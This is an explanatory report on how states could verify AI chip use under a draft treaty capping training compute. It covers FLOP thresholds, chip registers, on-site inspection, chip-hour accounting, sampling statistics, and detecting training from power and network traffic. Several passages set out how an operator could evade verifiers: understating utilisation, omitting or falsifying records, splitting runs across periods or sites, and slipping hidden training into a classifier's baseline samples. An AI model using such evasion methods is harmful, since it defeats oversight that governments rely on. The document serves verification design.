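# Verifying how AI chips are used and who is using them

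## What is to be verified, and for whom

Verifying AI chip use means checking from outside what a company's or country's AI chips have computed, and for whom. Governments would need it if they agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, because each would want evidence that the others were complying. No such agreement is in force. The methods come from research proposals and prototypes, and the closest thing to a working practice is US export controls on chips.

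An AI chip is a processor built for the large matrix calculations of AI. Other chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which cost roughly $30,000 in 2025 and performs up to 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second on 16-bit numbers. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Companies connect chips with fast cables into clusters, often of thousands of chips, to work on a single job.

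Training is the computation that creates or changes an AI model. The chips process large amounts of data and adjust, step by step, the billions of numbers ("weights") that determine how the model behaves. Inference is the computation that runs an existing model to produce output, such as an answer to a user's question, without changing the weights. Most chips that can do one can also do the other, so if an operator (the company or state that runs a data centre) claims that its chips only do inference, inspecting the hardware will not settle whether that is true.

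The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, treats this total in the *Summary* of its verification research as a useful but imperfect proxy for what the finished model can do. Chips are also far easier to police than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy, because chips are physical objects that a state can count, inspect and withhold. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced chips.

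A verifier, whether an international inspectorate or a rival state, therefore has to find out what these chips computed and for whom.

The second question arises because developers can use chips they don't hold, by renting capacity over a network. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names renting in another jurisdiction as a way around checks that depend on where chips are or where they were shipped. Identity also matters to the first question, because a limit on training applies to a training run rather than to a chip or an account. Suppose anyone who trains with more than 10^22 FLOP must report it. A customer who rents under a hundred names and passes the partly trained model from one account to the next could get close to 10^24 FLOP without any single account exceeding the threshold.

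### A draft agreement

Those two numbers come from a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. The two would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. The draft assumes that they do not trust each other and allows each to verify the other's compliance independently, through its own intelligence services as well as the common inspectorate.

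The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead under supervision if the member state reports the run in advance, hands over the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP, and waits for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no permission. The draft also bans post-training, which is further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. This lower limit applies to any model that predates the agreement, because otherwise a developer could keep improving a finished frontier model.

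To make the limits enforceable, the draft also caps hardware. No one may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 H100 chips) together outside a monitored facility, which is a data centre open to inspection. Chips count as together if they are in the same place, if their host machines have more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between them, or if someone has networked them to share a workload, wherever they are. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed the cap. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because very few private individuals own that much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and because a larger allowance would make it easier to spread a forbidden run over many small clusters.

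Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Two hostile parties can instead agree beforehand to limit the number of operations (FLOP) used in training. Scher and colleagues compare this to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

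The cap on training is strict enough that it would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. It was deliberately set low because no one knows at what scale the danger begins.

No coalition of this kind exists, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for one is missing. In 2026 there was a series of calls for the means to slow down. The best known is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies. It had 1,134 signatures when *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on it on 28 July, and it later reached 1,171. The signatories, who include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance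 tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but the letter does not commit anyone to limits or inspections.

### From chips to FLOP

One formula connects the cap on hardware to the caps on training:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The largest cluster that the draft allows outside a monitored facility has 16 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the cluster delivers about 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Dividing each threshold by that rate gives the time the cluster would need to reach it.

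| Threshold in the draft | What happens above it | Time for 16 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 5 years |

So the cap on hardware slows a forbidden run but does not prevent it. The run would take five years, which is a long time to hide a project, and in that time the chips would age and the staff might talk. The margin for post-training is much thinner, as someone with a few servers in a basement and a copy of an older model could pass the limit in half a year. Anyone with 16 chips could reach the monitoring threshold in three weeks, so below the cap, compliance with the duty to report depends largely on honesty.

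A verifier should also be wary of the 40%, because the theoretical ceiling is 100%, at which the same cluster would need 7 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. An H100 can also do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer gains no allowance by switching to the shorter format. But switching still roughly halves every time in the table.

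The same formula can be rearranged to show how many chips a violator would need to finish quickly. Completing 10^24 FLOP in 30 days at 40% utilisation takes about 960 H100s, which would cost some $30 million at 2025 prices. That is sixty times the permitted cluster, but still a small share of the chips in a modern AI data centre, where they could go unnoticed. The verifier therefore has to account for how many hours the chips ran as well as how many there are.

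### Why a FLOP limit weakens

A limit of 10^24 FLOP caps the amount of computation but not the capability a developer can get from it, which has been growing quickly. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better algorithms and data. At that rate, a model that is banned today because it takes 10^24 FLOP would take about 10^22 in a little over four years, and would then need no permission.

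The cap on hardware weakens in the same way. To give the same protection, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years it would be below a single H100, and the verifier would be moving toward inspecting consumers' computers, which Scher and colleagues consider perhaps unworkable and in any case wrong. Meanwhile, Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock of chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If both trends held, the world's chips could fill about ten times as many clusters of worrying size each year as the year before.

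Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main driver of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders had typically guessed higher, which is a concern for anyone hoping to verify training from a distance.

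In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous user of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, called this "really bad news" for most schemes that rely on verifying compute, because chips that nobody monitors might soon be enough for a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that how bad it is depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guessed that reproducing Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, would take about 10^26 FLOP even with the newest methods.

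Nesov's reply is more convincing for the draft agreement, at least for now. A run of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times the agreement's limit, and 16 H100s would need about 500 years to complete it. But four years of threefold annual gains would use up roughly that factor of a hundred. Anthropic's figures count more against looser schemes that would let large-scale training continue.

The threefold rate may not apply at the small scales where the draft sets its limits, because many improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one technique cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured gains at small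 scales. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared the results on fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44 in six years, or a little under two per year. A threefold gain each year would have given a factor of 729.

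This suggests that a low limit may hold for longer than the headline rate implies. The evidence is weak, though, because the runs were a thousand times smaller than the draft's lowest threshold and used public recipes, which leave out whatever companies keep secret. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own. Another jump of that size could come with little warning.

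The draft has two answers. First, when delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body may lower the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the Executive Council has to agree. Second, members would prohibit research on better training methods, and supervised runs could use only techniques from an approved list. Patel and Han's results imply that such a list must cover data preparation as well as model design, and the draft's definition of training methods does include data preparation. It is unclear whether inspectors could enforce the research ban. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, helped by the small number of people with the skills for this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

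Another option is to limit something closer to capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace themselves by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Better algorithms lower the loss, so a limit on loss would not become outdated as algorithms improve, as a limit on FLOP does. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks, including that pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A suspicious rival would also need access to the model to measure its loss, and that access is what a state would least like to give.

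### Why inference matters too

The draft agreement concentrates on training, which was reasonable in 2025 because running the models of the time did not obviously bring more dangerous ones much closer. Scher and colleagues noted that this would change once models can substantially automate AI research. Inference would then become a way of producing better algorithms, which make up for missing chips, so an agreement would have to control both training and inference.

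That condition is now closer to being met. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code as of May 2026. Writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic still sees a gap between its current models and one that could design its own successor. Even so, a state could obey every limit on training while running thousands of copies of an existing model as programmers and researchers. A year later, it could have methods for training much more capable models with 10^24 FLOP, which would make the limit less effective.

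Inference is harder to police than training. A treaty can cap the size of a training run, but inference consists of countless small requests with no natural total. Large training runs also tend to be detectable from the heavy traffic between chips. No such signal separates a model that is improving a training algorithm from the same model improving payroll software, because the chips do the same sort of work in both cases. To tell the two apart, someone has to look at the content of the requests, or at least at who is sending them, which is why Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to be more invasive.

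A more modest approach is to measure how much computation goes to each purpose. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing capacity and what share of AI research is done by AI itself. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose having independent auditors check such disclosures, then capping the share of capacity used to make models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its capacity for that research and 19% to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year, which they consider too short to be safe unless governments use the time to reach a more durable agreement.

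The proposed cap classifies work by its purpose, so research counts against it whether the chips are training a model or running one. This also gives a company a motive to label research as something else. A company can easily falsify a percentage if the auditor does not know the total, and it can use chips missing from its books for any kind of work.

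## Gathering the chips and accounting for their hours

Inspectors can't tell whether an operator has reported all of its computing unless they know how many chips it has. Under the draft agreement, they would first bring the chips into known buildings and list them. They would then work out how many hours of computing those chips could have supplied, and the operator would have to account for those hours.

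### Gathering and listing the chips

The draft gives members 120 days to find every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents on their territory and place it in a declared facility. Most AI chips are already in large data centres, which can stay where they are under the same owners if they accept monitoring. Smaller collections would move into bigger data centres, and their owners would keep using them over a network, as cloud customers already do. Governments could buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who bring theirs in. A member may not spread its chips over more sites than inspectors can cover. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

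The 120 days look optimistic even against the timetable that Scher and colleagues give for the search. Inspectors would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest would take two years. Inspectors can find the biggest sites using satellites and electricity records, but clusters below about 100 chips show few signs from outside. Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because they could break the limit soonest, but Scher and colleagues estimate that 100 chips running efficiently on 8-bit numbers would reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days. A hidden cluster just under that size could complete about six forbidden runs within the two years.

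Each member would also give the inspectorate a register of its chips, listing their location, type, number and serial numbers, and the links between them, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, and the owner could not sell its parts without permission. Otherwise an operator could report chips as broken, repair them and use them elsewhere.

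A register contains only the chips that somebody has declared. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early proposal for policing AI training through chips, Shavit (2023) therefore argued that governments should track each chip from the factory onwards, so that an owner could not secretly buy more and understate the total. Tracking is easier for new chips than for old ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) counted fewer than 20 plants making cutting-edge AI chips, but knew of no central record of the millions of chips already in use.

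### Keeping watch on the chips

Once the chips are on the register, inspectors need to check that they stay in place and track when they are running. Most of the equipment for this is ordinary. Cameras point at the racks, electricity meters sit on the units that feed the servers, and tamper-evident seals show whether someone has opened a rack but don't prevent it. Scher and Thiergart also propose routing all deliveries and removals through a few doors that both sides watch. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, already uses similar methods, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

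The building needs checking too. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) borrow another IAEA practice, inspecting a facility for hidden rooms during construction. They also point out that hidden power cables or unmetered backup generators could feed chips that the meters miss.

Periodic visits are the least intrusive way to use these measures, but they are far too infrequent on their own. Ten thousand H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, and an inspector who came a month later would still find every chip in place. Inspectors therefore need a trustworthy record of what the chips did between visits. In Shavit's scheme, the chips' built-in software keeps this record by occasionally saving a snapshot of the model in memory, and inspectors later examine a random sample of chips. Many chips already sold lack the security features this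 requires, so the cameras, seals and meters would have to keep the record for those chips.

Inspectors could read those records on site while the operator watches, so that no data leaves the building over a network. However, they might discover tampering or faults late. If an inspector found a broken seal and a dead camera after a 30-day gap, and the fault affected the whole facility, 10,000 chips could have done ten forbidden runs in that time.

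Continuous on-site verification shortens the gap. The draft requires it at declared facilities, and Scher and colleagues expect it to be necessary until monitoring technology is secure enough to work remotely. They note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already places two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses are not allowed to operate without inspectors on site.

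The main drawback is the risk to secrecy, because citizens of a rival state would be working a few metres from a company's most valuable models. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, host representatives accompany inspectors at all times. Escorts reduce the risk of theft or sabotage, but they have to be available day and night. The inspectors' wages matter less. If a facility with 10,000 chips needed 20 inspectors at $250,000 a year each, which is only a guess, it would pay $5 million a year.

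Switching the chips off is simpler. Inspectors need to confirm only that the chips have no power, and they learn nothing about the operator's models. But at $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use, leaving 10,000 H100s idle would lose $480,000 a day, or about $43 million over 90 days. Ten or eleven days of that shutdown would cost as much as the inspection team's guessed cost for a year. For 100,000 chips, the loss would be $4.8 million a day. These losses exclude the harm to customers who depend on the service.

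Inspectors therefore cost much less than a shutdown, and only an operator whose secrets were worth more than the chips' output would prefer a shutdown. The draft reserves shutdown for facilities where other methods don't give enough assurance, and Scher and Thiergart would use it in emergencies or while a new system is being set up.

### Balancing the hours

Cameras and seals show that the chips are present, and meters show when they are running. To find out whether those hours could conceal a forbidden run, the verifier turns to compute accounting. Its unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip available for one hour:

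unexplained chip-hours = capacity − verified use − verified downtime

Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. Declared use is what the operator reports, and verified use is the part of that report that the verifier has good reason to believe. According to Scher and Thiergart, the operator has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain to commit a violation.

Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways an operator can cheat in a declared facility. The operator can make a false declaration, for example by reporting a week of training as inference. The hours still add up to the correct total, so the verifier has to discover that the record is false. The operator can also leave the week out of its records, in which case the remaining records are all true and the verifier has to notice the missing hours. A check for one kind of cheating may not detect the other,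 and a sensible violator will choose whichever is less likely to be caught.

A facility with 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so it reaches 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. That is about 694,000 chip-hours. Over 90 days the facility can supply 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours. Less than 3.2% of them can remain unexplained, because anything more would leave room for a complete 10^24 FLOP run.

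A forbidden run takes the same number of chip-hours however large the facility is, so the permitted share shrinks as the facility grows.

| Over 90 days | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in chip-hours | 21.6 million | 216 million |
| Time for the whole facility to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| Unexplained share that allows 10^24 FLOP at 40% | 3.2% | 0.32% |
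| The same, with 8-bit numbers at 50% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| Unexplained share that allows 10^23 FLOP at 40% | 0.32% | 0.03% |

The 8-bit row uses settings that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, and a cautious verifier would plan for that case. The last row uses the draft's lower limit, which applies to further training of older models. In a facility of 100,000 chips, the verifier could lose track of about 42 minutes in three months under that limit.

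Probably no one could keep records this exact. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months is 2.9 million chip-hours, four times what a run of 10^24 FLOP needs. Baker and colleagues also warn that measurements from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared use. Their methods could work for those purposes and still be too coarse for the draft's limits.

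Utilisation is one of the main sources of error. An operator can document how many operations a job involved, but the verifier then has to convert operations into hours:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

If the operator understates its utilisation, the declared job appears to have taken longer than it did, and the operator can use the difference for other work. An operator whose chips achieve 40% utilisation could hide an entire run of 10^24 FLOP in the 10,000-chip facility by claiming 38.7%. With 100,000 chips, claiming 39.9% would be enough. Baker and colleagues note that real utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the skill of the programmers.

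The verifier can protect itself by assuming that every job ran as efficiently as possible, but then it will accuse honest operators. If it assumes 40% efficiency and an honest facility manages only 35%, an eighth of the chip-hours look unexplained, which is about four times the margin. Baker and colleagues suggest modelling each type of job more precisely and sending engineers to help operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. A rival state may not welcome that help, and a company may not want to explain why its code is slow. Measuring power use can narrow the uncertainty, but those measurements also contain errors.

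### How many records to check

No verifier could examine every job in a large data centre, so it would check a random sample of the operator's records, for instance by running part of the declared work again. Suppose a fraction f of the records is false. A randomly chosen record is true with probability 1 − f, and n random records are all true with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

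1 − (1 − f)^n

If 3.2% of the records are false, 93 checks find at least one false record with 95% probability. The number of checks needed depends on the false share and barely changes whether the operator has ten thousand records or ten million. A larger facility needs more checks because a forbidden run can hide in a smaller share of its records. With 100,000 chips, that share could be 0.32%, and 95% confidence takes 935 checks.

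This assumes that every record covers the same number of chip-hours, but a violator would try to make the records unequal. If the operator has 1,000 records and puts the whole forbidden run into one of them, 93 random picks will include that record only 9% of the time. The verifier can fix this by picking a chip and an hour at random, then checking the record that covers them. A record covering 3.2% of the facility's chip-hours then has a 3.2% chance of being picked in each draw.

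A check can also miss a false record. If each check detects one with probability d, the chance of catching the operator becomes 1 − (1 − fd)^n. With f at 3.2%, the verifier needs 186 checks instead of 93 if d is 50%, and 935 if d is 10%.

The formula holds only if the misses are independent, and they may well not be. If an operator can fake records that always pass, d is zero, and more checks of the same kind will not help. A verifier is probably better off running several different tests than repeating one test many times.

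Honest records can also fail because of a hardware fault or a missing file. If 1% of them do, a sample of 93 will produce at least one false alarm 61% of the time, so a single failure doesn't prove cheating. Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly burdensome responses: a request for clarification, a closer investigation of the suspect machines or staff, more intrusive access, and finally a pause while the investigation continues. An operator couldn't tolerate a quarterly check that led to a pause more often than not, so the verifier must resolve most failures at the first or second step.

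Even a clean sample leaves some doubt, which the verifier must account for. When 93 checks find nothing, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 3.2% of the declared hours are false. That is the entire margin, so the result is good enough only if every other hour in the facility is explained. Otherwise, the operator could take half of the run from false records and half from unexplained hours. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against such combinations by halving the threshold for each kind of cheating. In the example, the verifier would allow 1.6% for false records, which takes 186 checks, and 1.6% for unexplained hours.

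Sampling the operator's records can't reveal undeclared use, however large the sample. If the operator of the 10,000-chip facility keeps honest records for 20.9 million chip-hours and doesn't declare the other 700,000, none of the records is false, so f is zero and the formula gives zero for any n. The verifier can tell that hours are missing only by comparing the declared total with the facility's capacity, which requires an accurate count of the chips and of the time they were running.

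The same arithmetic applies to checking the register. If someone removes 322 of the 10,000 chips and runs them elsewhere for 90 days, they can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors who look for 93 serial numbers chosen at random from the register have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. This check can't detect chips that were never registered.

### Small remainders that add up

A violator can spread a training run over several accounting periods, because developers routinely save a partly trained model and resume later. If the 10,000-chip facility leaves 3% of its hours unexplained every quarter, it passes each time and has 648,000 unexplained chip-hours per quarter, just short of a full run. After six months the total is nearly 1.3 million, enough for almost two runs.

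The verifier therefore has to keep a running total of unaccounted hours. For 10,000 chips, the share of hours that may go unaccounted for falls from 3.2% to 0.8% when measured over a year, and to 0.16% over five years. The verifier could disregard old hours only if it were sure that no partly trained model survived from them, which is hard to rule out because such a model can fit on a few disks.

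Unexplained chip-hours at different facilities also add up. Ten facilities with 10,000 chips each might leave only 0.5% of their chip-hours unexplained per quarter, which would be an excellent result for any one of them. The total would be 1.08 million chip-hours, more than enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart expect that advances in distributed training will let sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each work together on one model. Limits on bandwidth would make this harder, but the sites could also take turns training the model, with someone carrying the partly trained model from one to the next on a disk. Inspectors would therefore have to control storage devices as well as chips.

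For these reasons the margin should apply to everything a state controls, which makes it tiny. A country with a million H100s has 2.16 billion chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs 0.03% of them, or 42 minutes on all the country's chips. If the stock of chips grew at the rate Emberson estimates, that share would shrink by more than two thirds each year.

Accounting on this scale could still be useful against larger runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 3.2% of the same country's quarterly chip-hours, the same share as in the 10,000-chip example. But the draft's limit is a hundred times lower, and bookkeeping alone seems unlikely to enforce it across a large country. Inspectors would also need evidence that the unexplained hours could not have gone into a single model, for example because the chips lacked the necessary connections.

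Idle chips can use up the margin even when nobody is cheating. Demand for AI services varies during the day, and operators keep spare chips running so that customers don't have to wait. If the chips in the 10,000-chip facility are idle a tenth of the time, they accumulate 2.16 million idle chip-hours, three times what a forbidden run needs. The operator has no output to show for those hours. It can switch off spare racks under a meter that inspectors trust, but the service will then respond more slowly when demand returns. It can also fill the time with work that inspectors can check. If it does neither, the verifier has to rely on power readings to tell idle chips from busy ones.

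Broken chips raise a similar problem. If 2% of the chips have failed but stay in their racks, they account for 432,000 chip-hours per quarter, or more than 60% of the margin. Inspectors could disconnect the failed chips and lock them in a sealed store. The chips would stay on the register, as the draft requires, but would supply no hours while the seals held.

### Military and other sensitive sites

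Armed forces and intelligence agencies also have data centres with more than 16 H100-equivalents, and many would refuse to admit foreign inspectors. The draft lets the inspectorate treat such sites differently. These sites might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security around each visit, while former frontier training centres would face the closest inspection. Scher and colleagues think this would make the agreement easier to accept, but they admit that different rules for different facilities could seem unfair.

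The greater danger is that the sensitive site becomes the obvious place to cheat. Shavit assumes an adversary that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant, and a facility that nobody may inspect makes that possible. A military data centre with 5,000 H100s that does not report how it uses them would have 10.8 million unexplained chip-hours per quarter, enough for 15 runs of 10^24 FLOP each. Careful accounting everywhere else in the country would not make up for that gap. Whistleblowers are also less likely there, since the state can choose loyal staff and keep most of them from knowing what the chips are for.

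Watching only the perimeter would not solve this. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors stood at the gates of former missile plants, where they could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them, but could not go inside. That works for missiles, which have to leave through a gate. At a data centre, a guarded gate would help to show that no chips had come or gone. Measuring power, heat and network traffic from outside would give some clues about what the chips were doing, but Scher and colleagues doubt that such clues are enough.

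Lighter inspection is easier to defend at a site with few chips. Fifty H100s supply 108,000 chip-hours in a quarter, about 16% of what a forbidden run needs, so a verifier could leave all of those hours unexplained and still have some margin. It could not do the same for six or seven such sites, or for one site over two years. A treaty that exempted small military clusters would therefore need to cap their combined size, and each side would have to reveal roughly how many chips its armed forces use.

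Operators could also remove the AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest moving non-AI work, such as some physical simulations, to ordinary processors. A weapons laboratory that did this would need no exemption for that work, though its simulations might run more slowly. This would not help an agency that wants the chips for AI. Its data centre would still have to accept automated monitoring or be switched off.

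## Inferring the work from power use and network traffic

Meters can show that a chip was busy, but not whether it was training a model or answering users' questions. A verifier could find out by reading the code, but few operators will want to show their code to a rival state. Workload classification instead infers the kind of computation from signs such as power draw, memory use and network traffic. A verifier can use these to judge whether a group of chips is probably training a model, running one or doing something else, such as a physics simulation, and roughly when the work started and stopped. These signs reveal little about the model's purpose or capabilities.

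### How training differs from serving users

Running a model takes a forward pass, in which the chip sends text through the model's layers to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which makes the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it.

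In a large training run, thousands of chips go through these steps together. They calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results and wait for the slowest chip. This cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models the chips as calculating for 55–80% of each cycle, with power falling by about 30% during the exchange. Because the chips are synchronized, their power swings add up, and a meter on the building's supply can detect the cycle.

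Power use is less regular when chips serve users. A chip first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation and power, and then generates the answer one word fragment at a time. Memory speed limits this second stage, so the chip draws less power. Requests vary in length and arrive at different times, and the software adds new ones to the batch as others finish, so power rises and falls irregularly.

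The difference in traffic is much larger. Chips training one model must constantly share their proposed changes to the weights, while chips serving separate users only have to receive prompts and send answers. Scher and Thiergart calculated the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model from 2024. In ordinary training, a group of 128 chips would send other groups about 131 gigabytes per second. In inference, the same group would need about 85 kilobytes of text per second, roughly 1.5 million times less. Both kinds of work can produce heavy traffic inside a group, because a large model has to be split across several chips.

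Memory use and job length are weaker signs of training. Training needs more memory than inference for the same model because it stores the weights, the proposed changes to them, and the optimizer's records. But inference software can fill the spare memory with users' conversations. A frontier training run lasts for days or months, but so does a public chatbot service. However, demand for the chatbot usually rises and falls over the day, while a training run keeps its chips steadily busy.

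### From labelled samples to alarms

A verifier needs examples from the site to use these signs. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code. While the operator runs its usual permitted jobs, an inspector reads the code to confirm what they are and records their power use and network traffic. The verifier then trains a classifier on these recordings (a program that sorts new readings by their resemblance to labelled examples) and sets a threshold for raising an alarm. After that, inspectors monitor only the readings. They review the code again if the readings differ from the samples or the operator changes its main jobs.

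The verifier can also run forbidden training on its own chips and give the classifier recordings of it as examples. However, those chips may behave differently from the operator's, and the verifier can only include the disguises it has thought of. Alternatively, the verifier can train the classifier only on permitted work and have it flag anything that doesn't resemble that work.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. Kimpson clamped a current probe around the chip's power supply, recorded 23.4 hours of work and scored each five-second stretch by how much it differed from samples of permitted work. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of stretches in a separate set of permitted recordings exceeded it. To avoid reacting to isolated high scores, the monitor raised an alarm only when three of five successive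 stretches exceeded the threshold. It detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden between bouts of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The rate is also very uncertain, because the chip was active for only half an hour of those 8.8 hours. A real verifier would have to combine readings from many chips before raising an alarm, which Kimpson did not test.

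The method also depends on samples that cover every kind of permitted job and contain no secret training. If inspectors fail to record one kind of permitted job, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly whenever that job runs, but the verifier will notice. It's worse if the operator secretly trains during the recording. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 that set the threshold, the monitor missed the best-hidden run completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Testing the monitor on known training would not have exposed the problem, because it still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training.

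Samples also go out of date. Short references that Kimpson built from a single day's inference flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. Inspectors would therefore have to record samples over several days and be sure what the chips were running each time.

### What the studies measured

Workload classification began as a way to manage supercomputers. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) offered researchers 3,430 labelled jobs using ten neural network models, with records of processor use over time. According to *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022), the cluster had 224 machines with two Nvidia V100 chips each, and the aim was to help operators of large data centres understand their workloads. Kimpson cites three other studies, from 2020 to 2024, that identified supercomputer jobs from their power draw, all on the assumption that nobody was trying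 to hide anything.

Work from 2026 is closer to what a treaty needs. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and rendering. The chips' built-in counters recorded nine quantities every second, including power, temperature and memory use. A classifier using these readings separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the rest. It also worked almost perfectly on undisguised jobs from chip types that Rahman and Tajdari had left out when fitting it.

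*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested a current probe outside the chip instead of the built-in counters. The study used 930 five-second recordings from one H200, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it was not trained on. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training, because memory speed limits this step and the chip briefly draws less current.

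These figures may not hold at another site. Kimpson tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings, which came from the same type of chip. One flagged all of the permitted prompt-reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of it but completely missed a hidden run that the first had caught. A verifier would not have known in advance which to trust.

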